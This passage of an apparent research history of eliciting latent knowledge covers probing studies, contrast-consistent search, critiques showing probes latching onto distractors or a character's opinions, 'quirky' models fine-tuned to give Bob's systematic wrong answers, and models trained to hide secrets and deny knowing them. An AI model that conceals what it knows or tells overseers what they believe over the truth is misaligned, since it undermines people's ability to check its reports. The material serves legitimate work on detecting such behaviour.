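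*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a later study, was more sceptical. It judged models by their predictions and concluded that they either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it. If they capture it without using it, a probe may find facts that hardly affect what a model writes. Li and colleagues had left open whether the models' wrong predictions came from errors in the state they represented. If a model represented the state correctly but still made a wrong prediction, it would have had latent knowledge in a sense close to ELK's. But Li and colleagues took their labels from the datasets' own records and the game's software, and they say most people would find the tasks very simple.

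### Human concepts in a superhuman chess player

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined its network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a month before the ELK report came out. They worried that if strong networks have nothing like human concepts, people may get only rationalisations of the networks' decisions instead of explanations of how the networks reached them. AlphaZero could provide a harder test than earlier networks, which had learned from human data and performed no better than people. Either fact might explain the human concepts found in those networks.

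A concept, in this study, is any function that gives a number for a chess position. McGrath and colleagues took some from Stockfish 8, another chess program, whose evaluation function scores such things as king safety and the mobility of the pieces. They wrote 116 more themselves, for features such as forks and pins. They drew positions from 100,000 recorded games between people. For a numerical concept c, they recorded the activations z at one layer, which has 16,384 of them, and looked for the weights w and constant b that minimise

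average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|).

The λ term penalises the size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small fraction of the activations. The researchers trained probes for every layer and at many stages of the network's training. As controls, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw position instead of the activations, and to predict random numbers instead of the concept.

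They tested each probe on positions it had not been trained on, using a score called r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² was very low early in training, began to climb after 16,000 training steps, and from 64,000 steps was above 0.75 after the tenth layer. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate at later layers. This suggests that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead, before AlphaZero's separate search procedure runs. A second training run gave very similar results.

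Other results were harder to interpret. Information about threats and the balance of pieces peaked at an early layer and then faded, perhaps because the network no longer used it or because later layers stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Probes never did well on some concepts, especially those involving pawns. That could mean AlphaZero lacks these concepts, or that a probe limited to a few activations misses information spread across the board.

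McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's scores differed most from Stockfish's. In 12 of these extreme cases, the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because its search will follow the exchange to the end, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to look ahead a little. The researchers call this mismatch a "difference of opinion" and found it in the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried.

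This is the closest that probing came to ELK in 2021. The researchers had trained the probe only to copy Stockfish's score, yet in these positions it seems to have departed from that score because of something AlphaZero had detected. A probe that simulated its labeller would have matched Stockfish's score anyway. The probe probably departed from it because it was too simple to compute the score itself, which favours using weak probes. But this is only a handful of positions, and any chess player can see that a queen is about to be captured. Stockfish's score was also not a mistake, since its evaluation function leaves out the capture by design.

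The paper also makes a first attempt to do without labels, by splitting the activations at each layer into recurring patterns and examining what each pattern responds to. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lack. It tested whether people could understand and apply these concepts by having four top grandmasters study examples of them.

### What a probe and a reporter have in common

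The reporter in the ELK report does much the same job as a probe. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that answers just one precise question, or one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. This is essentially a probe, except that it need not be linear. They thought even one trustworthy reporter of this kind would help, because engineers could then train a general reporter to agree with it. They also note that if a single neuron holds the answer, engineers could find that neuron by adding a sparsity constraint to training, and the λ term in the AlphaZero study is such a constraint.

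Researchers in both fields also worry about a classifier that gets the right answers in the wrong way. Hewitt and Liang want to rule out a probe that computes the answer itself when the network has not. The human simulator similarly answers without using what the predictor has computed about the diamond.

But the standard checks on a probe would not catch a human simulator. Testing on held-out examples shows whether a classifier works on new cases like those in its training data. In such cases the person and the predictor agree, so the human simulator passes. McGrath and colleagues make the general point about their own work that a held-out test confirms that a probe's success carries over to new positions, but that the probe may still have found a different concept that correlates with the intended one.

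Selectivity doesn't help either, because control tasks can show that a probe is too good at memorising, but not that it has found the wrong one of two things the network represents. Suppose a network represents both "the diamond is in the room" and "a person would think the diamond is in the room", each in a form that a linear probe can read, and the two always agree on the training data. A probe that reads the first would get the same share of the labels right as a probe that reads the second, say 99%. Accuracy on the control task depends only on the type of probe and the activations, so it is also the same for both, say 60%, and both have a selectivity of 39 points.

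The classifier also serves a different purpose in each field. Probing researchers use a probe's answers to learn about the network. If a probe has learned grammar by itself, its tags may be good, but researchers will draw the wrong conclusion about ELMo. The owner of the vault needs the answer itself, and needs it most where nobody can check it. In a more detailed design in the ELK report, a person asks a question about each clip and then judges the reporter's answer, so the reporter is trained on human opinions. Probing researchers more often had a recorded fact or a program to supply the correct answer.

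| Study | What the probe looked for | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|
| Alain and Bengio | The category of a picture | The image collection |
| Conneau and colleagues | Features of a sentence | A parser, or changes the researchers had made to the sentence |
| Hewitt and Liang | Parts of speech and grammatical links | A standard collection of annotated text |
| Li and colleagues | The state of a described world | The dataset's records or the game's software |
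| McGrath and colleagues | Chess concepts | Stockfish 8 and the researchers' own functions |

### Measured against the four claims

These studies give much stronger evidence for ELK's first claim, that a network's internals carry information about the world, than the ELK report, which argues for it using an imaginary vault. The report treats it as one sign of knowledge that a feature of the model's computation tracks a fact and so helps the model do well in training. Amnesic probing and the swapped-beaker experiment don't test for exactly this sign, but they come close by testing whether a model relies on what it represents.

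The AlphaZero study partly addresses the second claim, that some of this information exceeds what the overseer can check. AlphaZero plays better than Vladimir Kramnik, the grandmaster on the research team, and presumably detects things that he misses. But the researchers probed only for concepts that somebody had already written as a formula. They thought that a superhuman system might reveal unknown patterns in chess, and treated this mainly as an opportunity.

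Probing researchers had a general version of the third claim. They knew that a classifier can learn something that merely correlates with the intended property, and that labels contain mistakes. But in these studies nobody singles out what the labeller believes as something a probe might find, or argues that it would fit the labels at least as well as the truth. The researchers had little reason to, because when labels come from a parser or a chess formula, a probe that reproduces the labeller's output does roughly what they wanted, and they can settle disputes by looking at the sentence or the board.

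The fourth claim, that a solution should work however the model represents what it knows, conflicts with the field's usual practice. Some researchers used more powerful probes because a property might not be linear, but the control tasks gave them a reason to prefer weak ones, which work only when the network happens to represent a property simply. A scientist can accept a probe's failure as a result, though an ambiguous one, and McGrath and colleagues report their failures alongside their successes. Christiano and colleagues would count the same failure as a counterexample to the method.

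## Where did contrast-consistent search come from?

Every probe described so far learned from labels, so researchers could only use probes to look for things people already knew how to label. A year after the ELK report, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches a language model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as truth should. The paper applies probing to a problem very close to ELK, so its history matters for the dispute over origins. Collin Burns, its first author and then a doctoral student at Berkeley, has described how he arrived at the method.

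### A probe that needs no answers

CCS starts with questions that have two possible answers, such as yes or no. For each question, researchers write a contrast pair, which is two copies of the question with a different answer at the end of each. For example, they ask whether the sentiment of the review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, then end one copy with "positive" and the other with "negative". One answer must be right, but they don't need to know which. They run both copies through the model without changing its weights and record the activations at the end of each.

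The two copies also differ in their last word, so a probe could tell them apart without detecting anything about truth. To remove this difference, the researchers average the activations of all the texts with one ending and subtract that average from the activations of each of those texts, then do the same for the other ending. Suppose that one activation is 11 for a true text ending in "yes", 9 for a false one ending in "yes", 3 for a true one ending in "no" and 1 for a false one ending in "no". If "yes" is right half the time, the averages are 10 and 2. After subtraction, the activation is +1 for every true text and −1 for every false one, whatever the last word.

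The probe then computes a weighted sum of the normalised activations and converts it to a probability p that the text is true. Write x⁺ for the copy that answers "yes" and x⁻ for the copy that answers "no". Training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all pairs, of

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The part before the plus sign measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", this part is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The other part measures confidence and is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. To answer the question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", which are 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The result is 0.85, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

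Without the confidence part, a probe could give 0.5 to everything, which would be perfectly consistent but uninformative. The confidence part gives each such pair a loss of 0.25, five times the loss in the example. Confidence alone would not work either, because a probe could satisfy it by giving 0 to everything. The consistency part gives that probe a loss of 1.

The loss does not determine whether a high probe output means "true" or "false". A probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and reported the better one. This uses a little information from the labels. It also means that CCS can never score below 50%, because a probe that is right 45% of the time under one reading is right 55% of the time under the other.

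They also describe a way to tell which end of the probe means "true" without labels, provided that the model understands "and". If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence. The end where the probe puts that sentence is the false end. They did not use this procedure in their evaluations.

### Four points better than asking

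Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions, such as what a news article is about or how a story is likely to end. They mainly compared it with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model is right when asked directly. They adjusted the model's answers so that each of the two options came up half the time, which raised this baseline by about 4 points. As an upper limit, they trained an ordinary probe on the correct labels.

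| Model | Asked directly | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, 4 points higher than the 67.2% for direct questioning. The average leaves out T0 because that model had trained on nine of the ten collections, including some of the test questions, so its direct answers were unusually good. Leaving it out is reasonable, but with T0 included, the advantage falls to about 1.2 points. T5 accounts for more than 60% of the total gain across the five models in the average, and CCS did worse than direct questioning on RoBERTa. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much as that of direct questioning when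 the question was reworded.

Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS still works when a model's answers are wrong, which is the more interesting question for ELK. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping that the models would imitate them. UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

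This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The absurd answers hardly affected the other five models, so the test compares CCS with a badly misled model only once. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so it may have done worse because the text was unusual, rather than because it imitated falsehoods. The result also depends on where the probe is attached. CCS was unaffected on UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text, but on the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the model's own.

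DeBERTa, which learned by filling in blanks, provides better evidence. The researchers gave its original version product reviews with no blanks, and put the proposed answer in the middle of the text instead of at the end. The model's output at the end of such a text should reveal little about whether the answer is right. A method based on that output was 71.6% accurate, while CCS was 93.7% accurate. The activations therefore contained usable information that the output mostly lacked, although the task was easy, since any reader could check whether a review is favourable.

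CCS also transferred between tasks. A probe trained on one set of questions often did about as well on another set with different answer labels, which would be surprising if it had learned only which label was more common in its own set. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may have a general representation related to what is true. They were more cautious about what that representation is, and described CCS as finding a direction that gives accurate answers.

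### From clusters to consistency

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Burns described how the method developed. After thinking about the problem for some time, he became fairly sure that something like it should be possible, but his first experiments showed no sign of this. Then a technique based on principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, began to work some of the time.

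That early technique already used contrast pairs. It subtracted the activations for one copy from those for the other and looked for the direction in which these differences varied most. Because the copies are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, truth may well be the main source of variation. But Burns found that a good direction was often among the two with the most variation, though not always the first, and he came to doubt that variation was the right thing to measure. A network can double the scale of a direction at one layer and halve it at the next without changing its behaviour.

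He therefore looked for a direction in which the differences form two tight groups on either side of zero, which worked more reliably. The score to minimise is the variance within the negative group plus the variance within the positive group, divided by the variance of all the points. The score is about 0.02 for four points at −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, and 0.4 for evenly spaced points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying every point by ten does not change the score.

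Burns still thought clustering was an old-fashioned way to approach a neural network, and he wanted a method that did not depend explicitly on the geometry of the activations. He began to think of the earlier techniques as finding a direction that satisfies consistency conditions. After more experiments, he wrote those conditions into the loss, and this became CCS.

The paper also includes the earlier techniques, which do almost as well. The one based on principal components averages 70.1% and the one based on tight groups 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. So the contrast pairs probably contribute more to the method's success than the consistency loss does, even though the method gets its name and its connection with logic from the loss.

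The nearest predecessor that Burns and colleagues name for the principal-component version is a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and others on gender bias in word embeddings. It used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction. The researchers knew which word in each pair was which, whereas CCS doesn't need to know which copy of a question is true. But the idea of comparing matched pairs to find a meaningful direction came from the study of representations, and Burns's account of these steps doesn't rely on amplification or debate.

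The account has no dates, so it doesn't show whether he had started by 14 December 2021, when Christiano and colleagues released their report. The paper appeared a year later, so he would have had time to do all this work after reading the report, but he could also have started before it came out.

### What the paper cites

The paper's references connect it much more closely to AI safety than to probing. In the section on related work, Burns and colleagues cite the 2018 papers on amplification and debate as attempts to go beyond what people can supervise directly. They then say that ELK reframes this issue, and that their own problem is similar to ELK because both concern knowledge that people cannot evaluate. They therefore present ELK as a continuation of the work on supervision, as Christiano and his co-authors did. The one difference they name is that ELK is a theoretical problem about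 the worst case, while theirs is an empirical problem that researchers can make progress on with current models.

Their introduction explains the need for the method in similar terms. If people reward a model for answers that look true, it may learn to give false answers that they cannot recognise as false. The researchers cite a 2021 paper on aligning language models by Kenton, Geoffrey Irving and others, and Irving was also the first author of the debate paper. ELK's second claim, that a model has some information that an overseer cannot check, is therefore part of the motivation for CCS. Much of the third claim is too, since the researchers avoid human labels to avoid human errors.

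Burns and colleagues cite none of the well-known probing studies, such as Alain and Bengio's paper, Hewitt and Liang's work on control tasks, or Belinkov's survey. Yet they call their own classifier a probe and compare it with a probe trained on labels. The ELK report had omitted the same literature a year earlier. But linear probes were a common tool in machine learning by 2022, and researchers often use common tools without citing a source. The missing citations suggest that Burns and colleagues were not continuing the debate over what a probe's accuracy proves, though they may still have drawn on probing research.

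Burns and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2023, and listed "AI alignment", "honesty" and "interpretability" among its keywords. In the acknowledgements, they thank Jared Kaplan for suggesting experiments early in the project, and Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for discussions about the work's longer-term impact. On this evidence, Barnes and Christiano, who had worked on obfuscated arguments and imitative generalization, influenced what Burns thought the method was for, but there is no sign that they helped to design it.

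### ELK without the worst case

Burns (2022) wrote more freely in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, which was for readers who already worked on alignment. He imagines a future language model that has learned to predict news articles from their publication dates, including articles not yet written. Such a model would understand the world better than people do in some important sense, but no one would know how to find out what it believed. He calls the problem similar to ELK "in many ways" and accepts the ELK report's definition of honesty, but he rejects the requirement that a solution work in every conceivable case. He thinks it would be very helpful, and perhaps necessary, to use structure that trained networks happen to have.

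Burns's reasons for thinking that the method could work come from representation learning, the study of how networks learn useful descriptions of their inputs. Vision models learn to detect edges because edges are useful, and language models learn to represent sentiment because it helps them predict the next word. Representing truth might help in the same way. After several true sentences, a model should predict that the next one will be true, so tracking whether a text is accurate would improve its predictions. Researchers had also found that networks often represent properties like these as directions, and Burns mentions that linear probes were already the standard way to evaluate vision models trained without labels. He thought that alignment researchers underrated this perspective.

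Burns's reason for avoiding labels is closer to Christiano's concerns. A method that relies on human judgement will stop working once models know more than their judges, so its success on today's models is weak evidence about later ones. A method that never uses human judgement treats questions people can answer the same way as questions they can't, so success on the first kind is better evidence about the second. He saw an important gap in this argument. Current models learn from human text, and the feature that CCS finds in them may be roughly "what a human would say is true". A more capable model might represent that and, separately, what it itself believes.

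This is the distinction between the human simulator and the direct translator, in a setting with no labels to copy. Burns acknowledges that the paper doesn't address it, but he proposes an approach in his post. He expected a model to represent only a few features that behave like truth, and hoped to find all of them with something like CCS. Researchers could then tell the model's own beliefs from human opinion by using questions too hard for any person to answer. The feature for human opinion should give about 50% to each answer, while the feature for the model's own beliefs should confidently favor one. He credits this idea to Barnes in a footnote.

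A reader objected that people are sometimes confident and wrong, so a model's representation of human opinion could be confident too. Burns answered that researchers can choose the test questions and could use ones on which people have no opinion. This answers the objection if researchers can recognise such questions and if the two features behave on other questions as they do on these.

Burns's work contains ELK's first three claims, and he deliberately set the fourth aside. By then he had the ELK report and was discussing his ideas with Christiano and Barnes, so his post is poor evidence that a probing researcher would have reached the third claim alone. On AXRP in April 2024, the researcher Vikrant Varma introduced CCS as a very early proposal for solving ELK. He explained it by supposing that someone already had a probe for a model's beliefs and noting that the probe's answers should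 obey the laws of probability. This explanation derives the method from the problem, whereas Burns says he reached the consistency conditions by reinterpreting a clustering technique that already worked.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the post but thought Burns had put the emphasis in the wrong place. He thought a method without labels works when a model represents truth simply enough. In that case, an ordinary probe with a penalty on complexity should work too, because honest answers will be much simpler to extract than the answers of any cheating reporter in the ELK report. He therefore saw the core question as how simply a model represents truth, whichever method researchers use to look for it. He would also have used any available labels, and thought a method without them was mainly useful as a check.

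He was also less impressed by the results. A model that is about to give an answer presumably has a clear representation of something close to that answer, so he wasn't surprised that a probe could match direct questioning. He cared more about how far CCS could exceed it, and he estimated that CCS closed about half the gap between direct questioning and a probe trained on labels. The paper's averages give a lower figure. Measured from the adjusted baseline, CCS closes (71.2 − 67.2) / (83.7 − 67.2), or about 24% of the gap. Without the adjustment, the models' direct answers average 62.8%, and CCS closes about 40%.

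Christiano did not treat the remaining gap as a clear failure. A probe may learn from labels both which answers are true and what the task requires, such as what counts as a positive review. It can therefore do better than a probe that reports everything the model knows. The probe trained on labels is also linear, so it can't show how much truth the model represents in more complicated ways.

He was fairly hopeful about the main question. He thought reporting the truth would more likely than not be simpler for a model than working out which answer minimises its loss, at least until some time after models exceed human ability. He wanted researchers to test this on systems such as Go-playing networks, which have never learned from true sentences written by people.

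Burns replied that he had probably misunderstood slightly why others were sceptical of methods without labels. He still thought that such methods could do more than find simple features. He aimed to list enough properties of truth that only truth would have all of them, and he did not expect human oversight to help much with that. The probe did not have to be linear. In some preliminary experiments, a small neural network had performed about as well, though less reliably. He thought there was about a 75–80% chance that future models would represent truth in a suitable way, perhaps after some adjustment, and guessed that Christiano's figure might be 60%. He was surprised that he could find the feature without labels, because he would have expected to need them to train a probe.

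His reply was also his clearest statement on amplification. He said he might be pushing back more against methods that rely heavily on human feedback, "like amplification/debate", than against Christiano's current thinking on ELK. In an interview the next month, he said these methods had a reasonable chance of working but took up too much of the field's attention, and that he wanted more people to look for new approaches from scratch. He also called some theoretical work on alignment too focused on the worst case, because real networks generalise better than the worst case suggests.

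Amplification and debate therefore influenced CCS partly by giving Burns something to react against. This affected his choice of problem, but they deserve fairly little credit for the result, because anyone who expected models to surpass human judges would have had the same reason to do without labels. Burns could just as well have reacted against ordinary human feedback, which many laboratories were using by 2022.

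### How people received it

The paper quickly became well known among alignment researchers. According to a later review under Burns's post, written by January 2024, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about it, and Yudkowsky, who is seldom optimistic about such work, called it "Very Dignified Work!" The reviewer had expected the method to fail and was pleasantly surprised, but in hindsight no longer considered the original version of CCS especially promising. One reason is that the strongest feature left after normalisation may not be knowledge, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains.

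The reviewer also objects to how Burns and colleagues chose the "true" end of the direction. Direct questioning involves no such choice, so CCS has one extra yes-or-no setting fitted on the test set. The reviewer had not rerun the experiments, but relied on people who had looked into the issue. They reported that a fairer comparison significantly lowers the headline numbers, but that the general result still holds.

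In a draft of the review, the reviewer credited the paper with "introducing the idea" of discovering knowledge without supervision. Early readers persuaded the reviewer that this was wrong, and theוfinal version instead credits the paper with bringing much more attention to the idea. The reviewer adds in a footnote that the paper still introduced the idea to many academics. The correction suggests that the idea was already circulating before Burns showed that it could work, but the reviewer doesn't say whether it came from amplification researchers, probing researchers or someone else.

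Another commenter complained that many people had greatly overrated the paper's results. A reply suggested that the paper was popular because it came out soon after the ELK report, when ELK was new and exciting, because interpretability was fashionable, and because CCS gives truth a clear mathematical form. This is one reader's speculation about the paper's popularity, not about the method's origin. If the reader is right, the ELK report helped create an audience for a method whose design came mostly from representation learning.

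## Can probes separate what a model knows from what people believe?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) can find truth only if few other features take opposite values on a statement and its negation. Burns conceded that human opinion might be one such feature. From 2023 onwards, other researchers tested this possibility, first on CCS and then on probes trained with labels. Their experiments are the best evidence on whether probing can tell a direct translator from a human simulator, which is the central difficulty in the ELK report.

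### Cats, dogs and the consistency condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even one unrelated to truth, can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

The questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Are dogs mammals?" both have the answer yes. An irrelevant feature, such as whether the question mentions cats, might have the value 1 for the first question and 0 for the second. A probe could output this value for the copy of each question ending in "yes", and one minus this value for the copy ending in "no".

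| Question | Output for "yes" copy | Output for "no" copy | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Are dogs mammals? | 0 | 1 | No |

The two outputs for each question add up to 1, so the consistency part of the loss is zero. The smaller output is always 0, so the confidence part is also zero. The probe therefore has zero loss but gets only half the questions right, and reversing its direction would not help. The loss compares the two copies of each question but never compares different questions, so two questions allow four sets of answers with zero loss, and 100 questions allow 2^100.

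A second proof covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, as real ones do. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "yes" copy of a question and 0.2 to the "no" copy. Replacing each output with one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the probe's answer. The consistency part of the loss stays at 0.01. The confidence part in Burns's version falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards only outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by rewarding outputs near 1 equally, so the total loss stays at 0.02. The reversal works for any selection of questions, so for every probe and any other set of answers, another probe gives those answers at the same loss.

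The proofs show that the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth in particular. They don't show that a network's activations contain these features in a form that a linear probe can read, or that training would find them. Which feature a probe finds depends on which is most prominent in the activations, and that has to be tested by experiment.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on three language models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They trained 50 CCS probes in each setting from different random starting points. In one experiment they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt. Probes on Chinchilla had identified the sentiment of the original reviews well. With the added word, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, and many identified the random word every time.

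Real data is unlikely to contain those words, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then gave her view, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels now predicted Alice's opinion accurately, and their predictions depended little on the review. The effect was weaker in a model with extra training in following instructions, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

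In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting other texts by topic but gave no opinion from her on the text in question. She labelled those other texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. Of the three experiments, this is the closest to a human simulator, because the model has to work out what Alice would say. It is also the weakest result, since the other two methods mostly gave the right topic and neither of the smaller models showed the same pattern.

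In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues give another explanation for the second experiment. A probe could match Alice's opinion by detecting whether the prompt uses the same word twice, as when "Alice thinks it is positive" comes before an answer of "positive". The experiment therefore shows that CCS can miss the truth, but not that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

An ordinary probe trained on correct labels did well in all these experiments, but this doesn't mean that labels solve ELK. Correct labels could distinguish Alice's stated opinions from the truth because her opinions were right only half the time. In the vault, people's opinions match the truth on every training example, so labels cannot separate the two.

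Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few features resembling truth, so that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and his co-authors expected many, because features that track what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. Each of these features would also pass most tests of logical consistency. This was their hypothesis about future methods, and their experiments don't show how many such features there are.

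### What the consistency loss contributes

Another criticism is that when CCS works, it is mostly because of the contrast pairs. Scott Emmons argued this because Burns's older technique, which looks for the direction of greatest variation, is roughly 97–98% as effective, as Farquhar and colleagues report. Their own experiments largely support him. CCS and the older technique agreed more often than two unrelated methods of equal accuracy would. For example, two unrelated methods that were each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the questions.

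The similarity has a simple mathematical explanation. Let u and v be the scores that some direction gives to the two copies of a question, after normalisation has made each average zero. The variance of their difference is

E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv].

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when u and v have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A method that only looks for variation therefore rewards much the same things as CCS.

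Burns planned to list enough properties of truth that nothing else would have them all, but the property he had already written into the loss turned out to add very little. In some cases the wording of the prompt mattered more. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the methods that don't use labels more accurate. If those methods had been detecting what the model knew, an instruction like this should have made little difference.

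### The word "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found a more basic problem, which is that probes trained with labels can fail on negated statements. The researchers used Meta's LLaMA 30b and short statements on seven subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. Probes trained on six subjects were 81–83% accurate on the seventh, scientific facts, depending on the layer. When the facts were negated to make statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so these probes responded to it, but far too little. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

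CCS did no better on pairs made of a statement and its negation. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect the negation. This probe had a hidden layer of 100 units. The shortcut would be much harder to use with a linear probe, because normalisation gives the probe's weighted sum the same average for plain and negated sentences, but Levinstein and Herrmann say the other versions they tried had similar outcomes.

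Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better training data would not be enough. People can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and for those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "true or believed by most Westerners". If some labels are wrong, a probe for "commonly believed" may fit the labels better than a probe for truth. This is ELK's third claim applied to probes. They mention ELK as a research programme that would benefit from detecting lies.

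The laws of probability do not remove the ambiguity, because a probe for whether a statement is both true and commonly believed is as consistent as a probe for truth. If a model gives a 70% chance that a statement is both, it must give a 30% chance that the statement is false or not commonly believed.

Even an accurate probe may not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine somebody who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then reversing his predictions. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and wouldn't invest based on them. Similarly, Levinstein and Herrmann think a pattern in a model's activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it.

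### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes systematic mistakes when the prompt mentions Bob. In the addition questions, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 23 + 45 he rejects 68 and accepts 78.

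The researchers trained probes on prompts that mentioned Alice, where the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to read either one. They then tested the probes on prompts that mentioned Bob, where the two differ. This resembles the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the alternative to the truth is what the model is about to output.

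They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and a guess scores 0.5. They then worked out how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful reference probe each method had closed:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, an ordinary probe trained with labels on contrast pairs, closed 89% of the gap between them. A harder test used the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. The floor was then 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe's score 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from floor to ceiling.

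CCS closed 54% of the gap in the harder test. Because it needs no labels, Mallen and colleagues could also train it on all the questions, but then it closed only 15%. Avoiding labels therefore brought no benefit here. Varied wording also hurt CCS. On one model, it closed 67% of the gap when the questions shared a single template and none when they used a mixture, while the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

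One advantage of CCS was that it rarely followed Bob's answers when it had learned anything at all. Probes trained with labels sometimes followed them at later layers, so the researchers chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving the wrong one, and that a probe can recover the right answer without being trained on examples of the model answering wrongly. They are weaker evidence about ELK's main difficulty, because no probe had to distinguish the truth from what a poorly informed examiner believed. The models had also learned the subjects before being taught Bob's mistakes, and the fine-tuning changed them only slightly, so the original knowledge may have remained. When the researchers retrained all the weights of the smaller models instead, the best probe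 closed 69% of the gap rather than 76%. A model trained from the start to give answers that satisfy a mistaken examiner might be harder to probe.

### Secrets planted by researchers

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide particular facts. Their first model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals.

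Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) extended this to three kinds of secret. One model gives advice that suits a woman, for example on health, but denies knowing the user's gender. Its training data never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it from 500 examples of questions and suitable answers. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but refuses to reveal their content. A separate, smaller language model acted as the auditor, guessing the secret from whatever evidence a technique produced.

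Some techniques used the model's activations. The "logit lens" converts the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would be most likely to produce from them, and sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that people can interpret. Both helped the auditor, but the techniques that did best in all three settings needed no access to the model's internals. In these, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish the sentence.

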